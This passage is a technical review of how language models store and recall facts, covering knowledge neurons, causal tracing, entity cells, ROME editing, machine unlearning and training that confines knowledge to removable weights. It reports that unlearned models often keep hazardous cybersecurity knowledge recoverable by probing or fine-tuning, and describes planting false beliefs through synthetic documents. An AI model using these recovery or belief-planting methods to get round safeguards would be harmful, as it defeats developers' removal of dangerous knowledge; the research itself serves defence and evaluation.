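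Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store patterns, and that patterns aren't knowledge. Whether patterns count as knowledge depends on how "knowledge" is defined. If a pattern produced "Paris" however one asked about the French capital, and the model could draw the obvious inferences from it, it's hard to see what more a set of weights would need to qualify. But the method doesn't test for either of these things.

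In *Knowledge Localization* (2025), Chen, Cao and colleagues compared the neurons that attribution found for different wordings of the same fact in GPT-2 and Llama models. For some facts the neurons stayed much the same, but for many others they changed with the wording. Dai and colleagues had discarded neurons that didn't recur across wordings, so their figure of four neurons per fact may partly reflect that filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them.

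*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives stronger evidence against the idea that the neurons picked out by the attribution method store facts. Balogh applied the method to the last layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. When he zeroed the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Eight neurons were among the highest-scoring for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Balogh calls these routing neurons and compares them to highway signs that people have mistaken for warehouses. They push the model towards common words such as "the" and "in", so removing them makes the answer that earlier layers have already supplied more likely.

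He also added up the outputs of the layer's remaining neurons, strongest first, on 160 prompts to test whether they could produce the answer on their own. The right word reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. The layer produced "second" after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for the prompt about France.

The last layer is an odd place to look for storage, though, because the eleven earlier layers could already have contributed "Paris". Balogh accepts that middle layers promote right answers. His result is also hard to reconcile with the formula above, by which switching off a neuron with a positive score must lower the answer's probability. Either the neurons interact when all 20 are switched off at once, or his scores were not quite the ones the formula defines. In BERT, knowledge neurons for different relations barely overlapped, whereas his turned up almost everywhere. He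 leaves open whether Dai and colleagues' neurons store facts in BERT, but his result is a clear case where attribution scores are high for neurons that affect an answer without containing it.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues took a different approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They damaged the prompt, then looked for the one part of the computation whose repair would bring back the answer. Their method, causal tracing, has four steps, shown here with invented probabilities:

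1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 60 per cent. The researchers save the vector at every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. "Seattle" drops to 5 per cent. The loss of 55 points is the total effect.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there. If "Seattle" rises to 35 per cent, that vector has an indirect effect of 30 points.
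4. They repeat the third step for every token and layer, and average the results over many facts.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the total effect averaged 18.6 points over 1,000 facts. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in late layers helped because the model had already computed the answer by then. Restoring a vector in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped, and the vector after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points by itself. Restoring MLP outputs at that token in nearby layers recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. This difference is the main evidence that MLP layers recall the facts.

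A token's vector can't depend on later words, so the vector at "Needle" contains nothing from "is in downtown" and can't be an answer to the question. At most it holds general information about the Space Needle, perhaps including its city. It is also a running sum, so restoring it after layer 15 puts back everything the earlier layers added there, including the landmark's identity, which the noise had also destroyed. In principle, the restored vector might supply only "Space Needle", with later layers adding "Seattle".

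Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring early vectors while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The early vectors then lost most of their effect, so the MLP layers in between must have been necessary. This is good evidence that middle MLP layers take part in recall, but it does not show precisely where a fact is located. To get a clear signal, the researchers restored about ten neighbouring MLP layers at a time, and ten such layers in GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024), Zhang and Nanda found that choices such as how to corrupt the prompt can change which parts look important.

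### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the step where the model works out whom or what the prompt is about, which causal tracing had left unclear. They searched seven models of 7 to 8 billion weights for single neurons that each stand for one person, place or other thing, and called these neurons entity cells.

The name alludes to the grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Interest in the idea revived in 2005, when Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron in an epilepsy patient that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to those of other celebrities. But the same group argued in 2008 that such neurons probably weren't grandmother cells, because if each stood for only one of the thousands of people a patient knows, finding one with a hundred or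 so pictures would have been very unlikely.

Yona and colleagues had the advantage of being able to record every neuron. For each of 200 popular entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured each neuron's activation at the last token of the name, relative to its usual range on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

score = (mean activation)² ÷ standard deviation

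A neuron with activations of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts scores about 122. One with activations of 0, 10 and 20 has the same mean but scores only about 12 because its activations vary more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99 per cent of entities.

Some neuron always ranks first, so the ranking proves little without the experiments that followed. In the first, the researchers multiplied the chosen neuron's activation by a negative number. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, on a scale set against its guesses about unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

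Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 changes its contribution four times as much as switching the neuron off, because it removes the contribution and then subtracts three times as much again. The model may be failing because the reversed activation pushes it away from "Obama", and it might have managed well enough with the neuron switched off. The Trump control is also easy to pass, since a neuron that is near zero on "Trump" stays near zero when multiplied by −3. Applying the same multiplication to another neuron that is just as active on "Obama" would be a fairer test.

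The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the entities, and activated one neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right entity's neuron put the answer among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3 per cent of the time. The figure was 1.8 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron, and the same when they used the average vector alone. For each entity, the researchers tried nine activation strengths, up to 200 times the basic one, and used whichever worked best, so 63.3 per cent is probably too high. Still, activating a single neuron was often enough to make the model answer about the right entity.

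It doesn't follow that the neuron holds the facts. The Obama neuron is in the third layer and adds the same vector whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so the 25 layers after it have to supply "Michelle" or "Hawaii". Yona and colleagues therefore describe such neurons as access points to distributed circuits.

Some of these neurons are not specific to one entity. The full list gives one neuron for both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. The search looks only at the last token of a name, so it may have found neurons for "Madrid" and "Troy". The neurons aren't simply tied to spelling, because the Paris neuron also ranked first for the city's name in other scripts, and the Obama neuron for most misspellings of his name. But the ranking favours neurons that respond steadily to one entity and doesn't require them to be inactive for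 others, so the other neurons on the list may also have further meanings.

The results outside Qwen2.5 are much weaker:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities whose facts activation restored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The last column allows up to five neurons per entity, although in Qwen2.5 one was enough for 74 of the 75 entities. The chat version of Qwen2.5 kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so these neurons survive ordinary fine-tuning. But in Llama and Mistral only 5 entities in 200 passed both tests, so it would be wrong to say that language models in general have a neuron for each famous person.

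### From the entity to its attributes

Geva, Bastings and colleagues had already described recall as a sequence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Early layers combine information from the subject's name at the name's last token. MLP layers then add many of the subject's attributes there, and attention in later layers picks out the attribute that answers the question. An entity cell would belong near the beginning of this sequence.

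Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined the middle of this process in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first froze the vectors at Merkel's name after a given layer, so that every later layer received those same vectors, and looked for the earliest layer where they could do this and the model would still answer "German". Across the prompts, the earliest such layer was on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen3.

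They then looked for layers the model didn't need. To skip a layer, they gave it the vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and passed Merkel's vectors only through the layers they kept. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layer. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen3, counting the initial vectors as a step. A third of Llama's routes and 79 per cent of Qwen3's skipped at least one layer along the way.

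When the search could also use later layers, it found a second route for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen3. These routes were longer and finished much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of one route to the end of the other and still get the right answer. The search was greedy, always making the longest jump that worked, so it may have missed other routes. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model ever uses the second route when nobody is interfering with the model, and the route could be a leftover of training.

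They conclude that a fact is stored across several layers, but their experiments show only that several layers have to process the name. They say that one of these layers may retrieve part of the answer, or may only convert what is already there into a form that another layer can use. A layer that only converts is necessary but stores nothing about Merkel. They also suggest that this explains why an edit can work far from where tracing locates a fact, since the edit only has to disrupt some necessary stage.

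Studying whole layers is also too coarse to reveal the role of single neurons. A route through six layers might depend on six neurons or on 60,000, and the first of them might well be an entity cell. So one neuron could identify Merkel even if it takes several layers to produce "German".

The second routes are harder to reconcile with entity cells. If four facts in five have a backup, it is unclear why interfering with one neuron should make the model forget Obama. Reversing the neuron may corrupt the residual stream, which any backup would also have to read. In that case, setting the neuron to zero should do much less damage than reversing it. Or the models may differ, because Hochman and colleagues worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and the evidence for entity cells is weak in both. Running their search on Qwen2.5-7B, with and without the Obama neuron, would help decide between these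 explanations.

In one direct test of identity, they copied the subject's vector into a different prompt, designed to make the model write out the name, and tried this at each step of the route. It worked at one or more steps in only 12.9 per cent of the main routes in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen3. This is evidence against a universal stage at which the model establishes who is meant, but it isn't decisive, because a vector could distinguish Merkel from everybody else without enabling the model to write out her name.

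### The same fact in different formats

A model might retrieve a fact by several routes and still keep a single copy of it. Elhelo and colleagues, who found separate sets of components for the same fact in different formats, also looked for separate copies by following 230 facts in six formats through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could name France's capital in answer to an open question, and had learned how to do multiple choice, should also get it right in multiple choice. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 testable cases, the model had not made this kind of transfer by the expected point. For a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3 per cent.

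However, a format counted as learned once the model reliably got a quarter of the facts right in it. A model at that stage is still bad at multiple choice, and can get a question about France wrong for that reason alone. A second analysis avoids this problem. If the model kept each fact in a single store, one would expect its scores to be predictable from how hard each fact is and how hard each format is. But in the finished 7B model, 23 per cent of the variation came from particular combinations of fact and format.

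The experiments on components support the same conclusion. When OLMo-2-7B was asked about countries' official languages, switching off the set of components for one question format cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 per cent, but cut accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, by at most 8 per cent. When a model reasoned step by step before answering, it largely recovered from losing the set for the format being tested, but losing the sets for other formats reduced its accuracy more than when it answered directly. It seems to retrieve the fact the way it would for another question format.

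The contents of these sets are less certain. The search penalises any component whose removal affects the same fact in another format, so it would exclude a store shared between formats, if one exists. It might instead select the components that carry the fact from that store to a multiple-choice answer. Removing those would ruin multiple-choice answers but leave answers to open questions intact, which matches the observed result. For the same reason, the search would exclude an entity cell for France, which helps with every question about the country. One model could therefore contain both entity cells and format-specific sets, and each search would detect only one of them.

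### Many neurons, but readable ones

Even if the attributes are spread out, each neuron that carries them may be interpretable on its own. Shone and Dunlap found facts spread over neurons for related concepts, and report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They describe recall as following several interpretable paths. On their account, storage is distributed but can still be interpreted, contrary to a common assumption. However, "related" is a broad term, since a neuron for European cities is related to the capital of France and to several thousand other facts.

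Researchers disagree about whether neurons are the best units to study. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders and found that the features had more influence on the facts a model expressed and were easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as such features. They also traced how a model goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small sets of neurons responsible for particular steps, such as mapping the city to the state. These results support opposing views, although a few neurons are more likely to handle a reasoning step used for hundreds of cities than a single fact about Dallas.

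A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be unsafe to remove. For example, removing Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron to make the model forget the evangelist would also damage its answer about the password cracker.

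## Editing a fact and removing knowledge

Causal tracing suggested that a language model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers. If so, changing the weights of one such layer should be enough to change a fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tried this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which can make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris.

### How ROME changes a fact

ROME changes only the outgoing weights of the neurons in one MLP layer. These weights form a matrix, W, which Meng and colleagues treat as a memory that stores keys and values. A key, k, is the list of all the layer's neuron activations at one token, and its value is the vector Wk. In Geva and colleagues' lookup table, by contrast, each neuron had its own key.

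To find the key for the Space Needle, the researchers run the model on the name after 50 short random openings, record the activations at the name's last token, and average them. To find the new value, v, they search for a vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark stays a landmark. They then change W so that it returns v for k:

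W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over many keys from ordinary text, known as their uncentred covariance, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The division in the second line makes W′ return exactly v for the edited key. Of all the changes that do this, the formula gives the one that disturbs the other keys' values least, measured by total squared error.

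The change is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers, Λ, multiplied by one row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. A single edit can still alter nearly all of the weights in W, which number about 10 million in GPT-2 XL.

A layer with two neurons and two outputs can show how an edit spreads. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. Suppose the edit gives the key (1, 0) the new value (0, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

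| Key | Overlap with the edited key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The last key overlaps with the edited one by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change. If it belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also shift the location the model associates with that landmark partway from Seattle to Paris.

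In a real layer, C reduces this spillover for common keys but increases it for rare ones. Suppose the first neuron is very active on most text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edited key is (1, 1). Without C, the key (1, 0) would receive half of the change. With C, it receives 1 per cent, but the key (0, 1), which uses the less active neuron, receives 99 per cent instead of half. Tests on ordinary text could easily miss the damage to rare keys.

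Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL and counted how often the false answer became more probable than the true one, and how often the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

| Method | False answer ahead | False answer ahead, question reworded | True answer ahead for similar subjects |
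|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After the edit about Curie, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it still wrote that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the answers, which is further evidence that those neurons don't contain the facts. ROME's edits were weaker on reworded prompts, where the false answer led the true one by 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the original prompt.

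### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and token. It worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, the same region they had found by tracing. They took this as confirmation that the MLP layers there store the facts.

Both results were averages over many facts, however, and averages can agree even when the results for individual facts don't. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and a related method edit within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts in other layers. If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, editing layer 6 should change a fact traced to layer 6 more easily than one traced to layer 17.

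Hase and colleagues found that edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was stronger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. They found a connection in a different task, where the edit had to restore the true answer after noise had corrupted the subject's name. Even there, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

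One weakness of the comparison is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this weakens the original inference just as much, because if an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there.

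ROME can succeed in so many layers because the search for v accepts any vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The edited layer may have held the old fact, or the new vector may be strong enough to override what other layers contribute, as the extra neuron in layer 20 did in the first section's invented model.

The arithmetic also works even if W was not a memory for facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same edit to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and starts from the observation that any linear transformation can be treated as a memory of keys and values. A matrix of random numbers can therefore be treated as one too.

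Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME at the default layer in a standard software library. This is reasonable if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but a successful edit is then no longer intended as evidence of where the model stored the original answer.

### What an edit fails to change

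Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris should also change many of its other answers, including which country the tower is in and what currency visitors need. ROME optimises its new vector only for the one new statement, so any further changes depend on how the rest of the model happens to use that vector. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested these consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that editing methods failed to change a model's knowledge consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

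Edits fail on reversed statements because, according to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In the second sentence, the model has to produce the tower's name, but the key that ROME changed belongs to a token the model hasn't reached yet.

Synonyms are a problem too, because ROME takes its key from a particular name. "New York" and "the Big Apple" end in different tokens and may produce quite different keys, in which case an edit to one would hardly affect the other. The usual tests would not detect this, because Hase and colleagues' reworded prompts always keep the subject's exact wording. A high score therefore shows only that the edit still works when a question about the same name is reworded. Niu and colleagues tested ROME on both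 synonyms and reversed relations and found that its edits often failed to carry over.

Further edits can also damage earlier ones. In the two-neuron example, the first edit changed the value for the key (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). A second edit can restore that value to (0.6, 0.8), but the key (1, 0) then returns (0.36, 0.64) instead of the (0, 1) set by the first edit. The key (0, 1), which the first edit left alone, now returns (0.48, 0.52). Real layers have far more room, but thousands of edits can use it up. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that models lost earlier edits and general abilities gradually at first, and then abruptly.

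Newer evaluations suggest that the early scores were too high even for single edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested current methods under conditions closer to ordinary use and measured a success rate of 38.5 per cent, against 96.8 per cent in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had given the model the preceding words of the correct answer at each step. If the answer was "New York City", for example, the test would supply "New York" and check whether the model added "City", even if the model would never have started with "New". They also found that current methods failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

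Changing a fact through further training seems to work better than ROME. In *Believe It or Not*, a test from October 2025 summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers fine-tuned models on generated documents written as if a false fact were true. The researchers judged that this sometimes gave the model a genuine belief. Training probably works better because the documents present the fact in many contexts and from both directions, whereas ROME changes the response to one key. If a model learns a fact separately for different question formats, as Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest, changing one key will often not be enough.

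### Making a model forget

An edit only has to change an answer, but unlearning is supposed to leave a model without the knowledge, however anyone asks for it. Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024) gives copyright and the legal "right to be forgotten" as reasons for unlearning, and Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) adds errors and unsafe behaviour that developers discover only after release. Developers could delete the relevant texts and retrain the model from scratch, but this usually costs too much for a large model.

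Gradient ascent, one of the oldest alternatives, reverses the training rule from the first section on the texts that the model is supposed to forget:

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

Each step now raises the error on those texts. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, a few steps might reduce it to 0.01. But the error L depends only on the model's output. In the invented model, the error would rise if we weakened the 400 neurons that support "Paris" or if we strengthened a single neuron that opposes it. Only the first change removes anything, but the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

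*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that alters a model's internal activations. RMU lowered scores on these questions while largely preserving the model's general ability in subjects such as biology and computer science. The same uncertainty applies here, because a low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer expresses it in that kind of test.

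In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that they had made Meta's Llama 2 forget the world of Harry Potter. According to MATS, a research training programme, a later evaluation found that the altered model did about as well as the original on question-and-answer tests about Harry Potter and represented the knowledge in much the same way. But it had lost some knowledge of related subjects.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that they tested 23 models on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions in the cybersecurity part of WMDP. On the standard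 test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of random guessing, while their general performance held up. But when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave each possible answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

They found two broad ways this happens. Some methods add noise when the text is about cybersecurity, which disrupts how the model calculates the answer. With others, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. Both kinds of method lower the score but leave much of the knowledge in the weights.

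"Most of the questions" is a coarse threshold that groups a model that kept 55 per cent of its answers with one that kept 95 per cent. It also doesn't show that the other nine models forgot, since their knowledge may be hidden from this measure too. The 23 are versions of models, and several can come from the same family of methods, so they aren't 23 independent attempts at unlearning. Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia adds that the results don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

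They do suggest that the standard test can give the wrong methods higher scores. Shone and Dunlap think a method that really removed the knowledge might score worse, because knowledge of attacks overlaps with knowledge of ordinary computing. Deleting it would damage the general performance that the test also measures, while only hiding it would not. This conflict between removing knowledge and preserving performance is hard to avoid if facts are spread over neurons that also serve other facts, as the previous section's evidence suggests.

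A second study, published a week later, points to the same conclusion. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled experiment at Microsoft Research in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but gave different results when researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that models revealed supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3 per cent of tests. This was the highest result, so it is a poor guide to the typical one. It would also be more informative alongside the score of a model that had never learned the facts.

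### What would count as removal

If unlearning has worked, the model should behave like one whose training never included the knowledge. Such a model could still answer some questions correctly. If it had never read that Paris is the capital of France, it could infer this from articles about the French parliament, or guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score far below 25 per cent would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if something in it still identifies that answer.

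Testers also need to ask in many formats, since a model can fail to give a fact in a multiple-choice test but still give it in answer to an open question. No set of questions covers every way of asking, so some researchers test whether the knowledge returns after further training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of training designed to undo them, and that models aren't organised in a way that suits precise removal of knowledge.

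A failure of this kind does not prove that the knowledge was still in the model, because the extra training may have taught it again. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add substantial new information to the model, so a model could fail even if unlearning had removed all the targeted knowledge.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* proposes a criterion that avoids most of this problem. Suppose a model has been trained to forget the birthdays of 100 unrelated people. Testers retrain it on 50 of them and ask about the other 50. Nobody can work out one stranger's birthday from another's, so the retraining can't have taught the model the second 50. If it gets them right, they were still in the weights. If it does no better than guessing, that is fairly good evidence of removal,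 though a different kind of training might still bring them back. A correction to the post says that unlearning did seem to remove information in one case, where the model had learned artificial facts through fine-tuning. Facts that a model meets throughout its original training may be harder to remove.

The criterion works less well for connected knowledge. Someone who relearns half of a chemistry course can work out some of the rest, so a rise in the score would be ambiguous. Testers would need to give the same training to a model that had never studied chemistry and compare how fast the two models improve.

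Another approach is to inspect the weights directly. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, object that evaluations rely mostly on behaviour and don't check whether the knowledge is still in the model's parameters. This is easiest to check in a network small enough for researchers to interpret. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) uses two-layer networks trained on logical formulas. Each clause of a formula counts as a concept, and researchers can identify the weights that encode it. In a language model, researchers first have to find those weights, and may find only some of them. If four facts in five have a second route, as Hochman and colleagues' experiments suggest, researchers who inspect only the first could wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

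Recent work suggests that removal can be improved. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) removed concepts by editing the features that encode them in the parameters, and report that this was more precise and reliable than earlier methods. UNDO, a more drastic method that MATS also describes, first applies unlearning, then adds noise to a copy of the model's weights and trains the noisy copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy is meant to learn what the unlearned model still expresses, without the knowledge that unlearning suppressed but did not remove.

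On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, a model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted recovery of the removed knowledge as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power needed for retraining. If large models require a similar share, developers may do better to design the original training so that they can remove the knowledge later.

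## Training a network so that knowledge stays in one place

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, which is partly why knowledge of one subject ends up mixed with knowledge of others. Developers can instead limit which weights a text may alter, force most weights to be zero, divide the network into experts, or give it a separate table for information it only needs to look up.

### Confining updates to chosen weights

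In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues changed only the training step that updates the weights. The model reads a text and makes predictions as usual. But if the text has a label such as "virology", the training algorithm blocks some of the resulting updates, so that the text mainly changes weights set aside for virology. After training, the developers delete those weights.

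What a network learns from unlabelled text can end up in the same place as what it learns from labelled text. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues reserved one number in the residual stream for predicting the word "California". After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had received no special treatment. The researchers call this absorption. Labelled text makes one part of the network useful for a subject, and that part then helps predict unlabelled text on the same subject. This leaves a smaller error, so the unlabelled text changes the other weights less.

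*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It calculates all the updates normally, then discards the updates to weights the developers mean to keep. The earlier version blocked the error signal partway back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to other weights.

A model with one virology weight in a kept block and one in a removable block can illustrate the method. On virology text, the model's output is the sum of the two weights, and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at 0, and each update moves every weight it is allowed to change by half of the remaining error.

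| Batch of text | Blocks used to predict | Blocks updated | Kept virology weight | Removable virology weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as virology | both | removable | 0 | 0.5 |
| Labelled as virology | both | removable | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled, but about virology | both | both | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Labelled as football | kept | kept | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The football batch changes other weights in the kept block, because that block has to learn football without the removable one. Deleting the removable block then leaves a virology output of 0.125. The usual alternative is data filtering, which discards the labelled virology text before training. A filtered model would still train on the unlabelled batch, which would raise its only virology weight from 0 to 0.5, so it would learn four times as much from the virology text that the filter missed.

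However, the order of the batches matters. If the unlabelled batch had come first, it would have raised both weights to 0.5, and deletion would have left as much virology as filtering does. The method therefore needs enough labelled text early in training to make the removable block useful.

### When some of the labels are wrong

Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In one test, a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, so 144 million tokens of it could change any weight. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent as many. A filter that relied on the labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The tests covered models with 8 to 64 million weights, and less Spanish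 leaked into the remaining weights of the larger ones.

Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two share few words. Biology is harder to separate because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain some of it. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model predicted biology articles no better than an ordinary model that had completed 1 per cent of its training. Two models trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model that had completed 4 to 5 per cent.

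The deletion also removed some of the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. An ordinary model could have done as well on those subjects with 38 per cent less computing. The figure was 7 per cent for a filter that removed only biology articles, and 67 per cent for one that also removed the related subjects. On general knowledge, the figure for masking was about 5 or 6 per cent (the paper gives both), while the filtered models did better than an ordinary one because they used the saved computing to train on additional general text.

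The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text to see how quickly the biology knowledge came back. RMU, the method for unlearning after training, lost its effect within 50 steps. The masked model took 350 steps to catch up with the ordinary one, as did the model trained with the strict filter.

However, the masked model was poor at biology even before the deletion. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85 per cent less computing. Much of the biology was therefore missing already, so it's no surprise that relearning took as long as it did for a model trained on filtered data. A looser version of the method learned more biology, and the equivalent figures were 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after it. This is better evidence that training can put knowledge where it can be removed, although the removal is less complete.

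Deleting neurons can also damage a model's performance on unrelated text. In Cloud and colleagues' largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the virology neurons raised the error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with brief training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by retraining it on two examples. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above on web text, so only a small part of the damage was both specific to virology and lasting.

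In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) went further by adding a small removable module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch on any combination of the modules, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. When every text was labelled, the method nearly matched the results of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

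With half the texts labelled, the modular model did as well on the subjects it was supposed to lose as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85 per cent of the way through. The modules clearly helped, but a lot of the knowledge remained.

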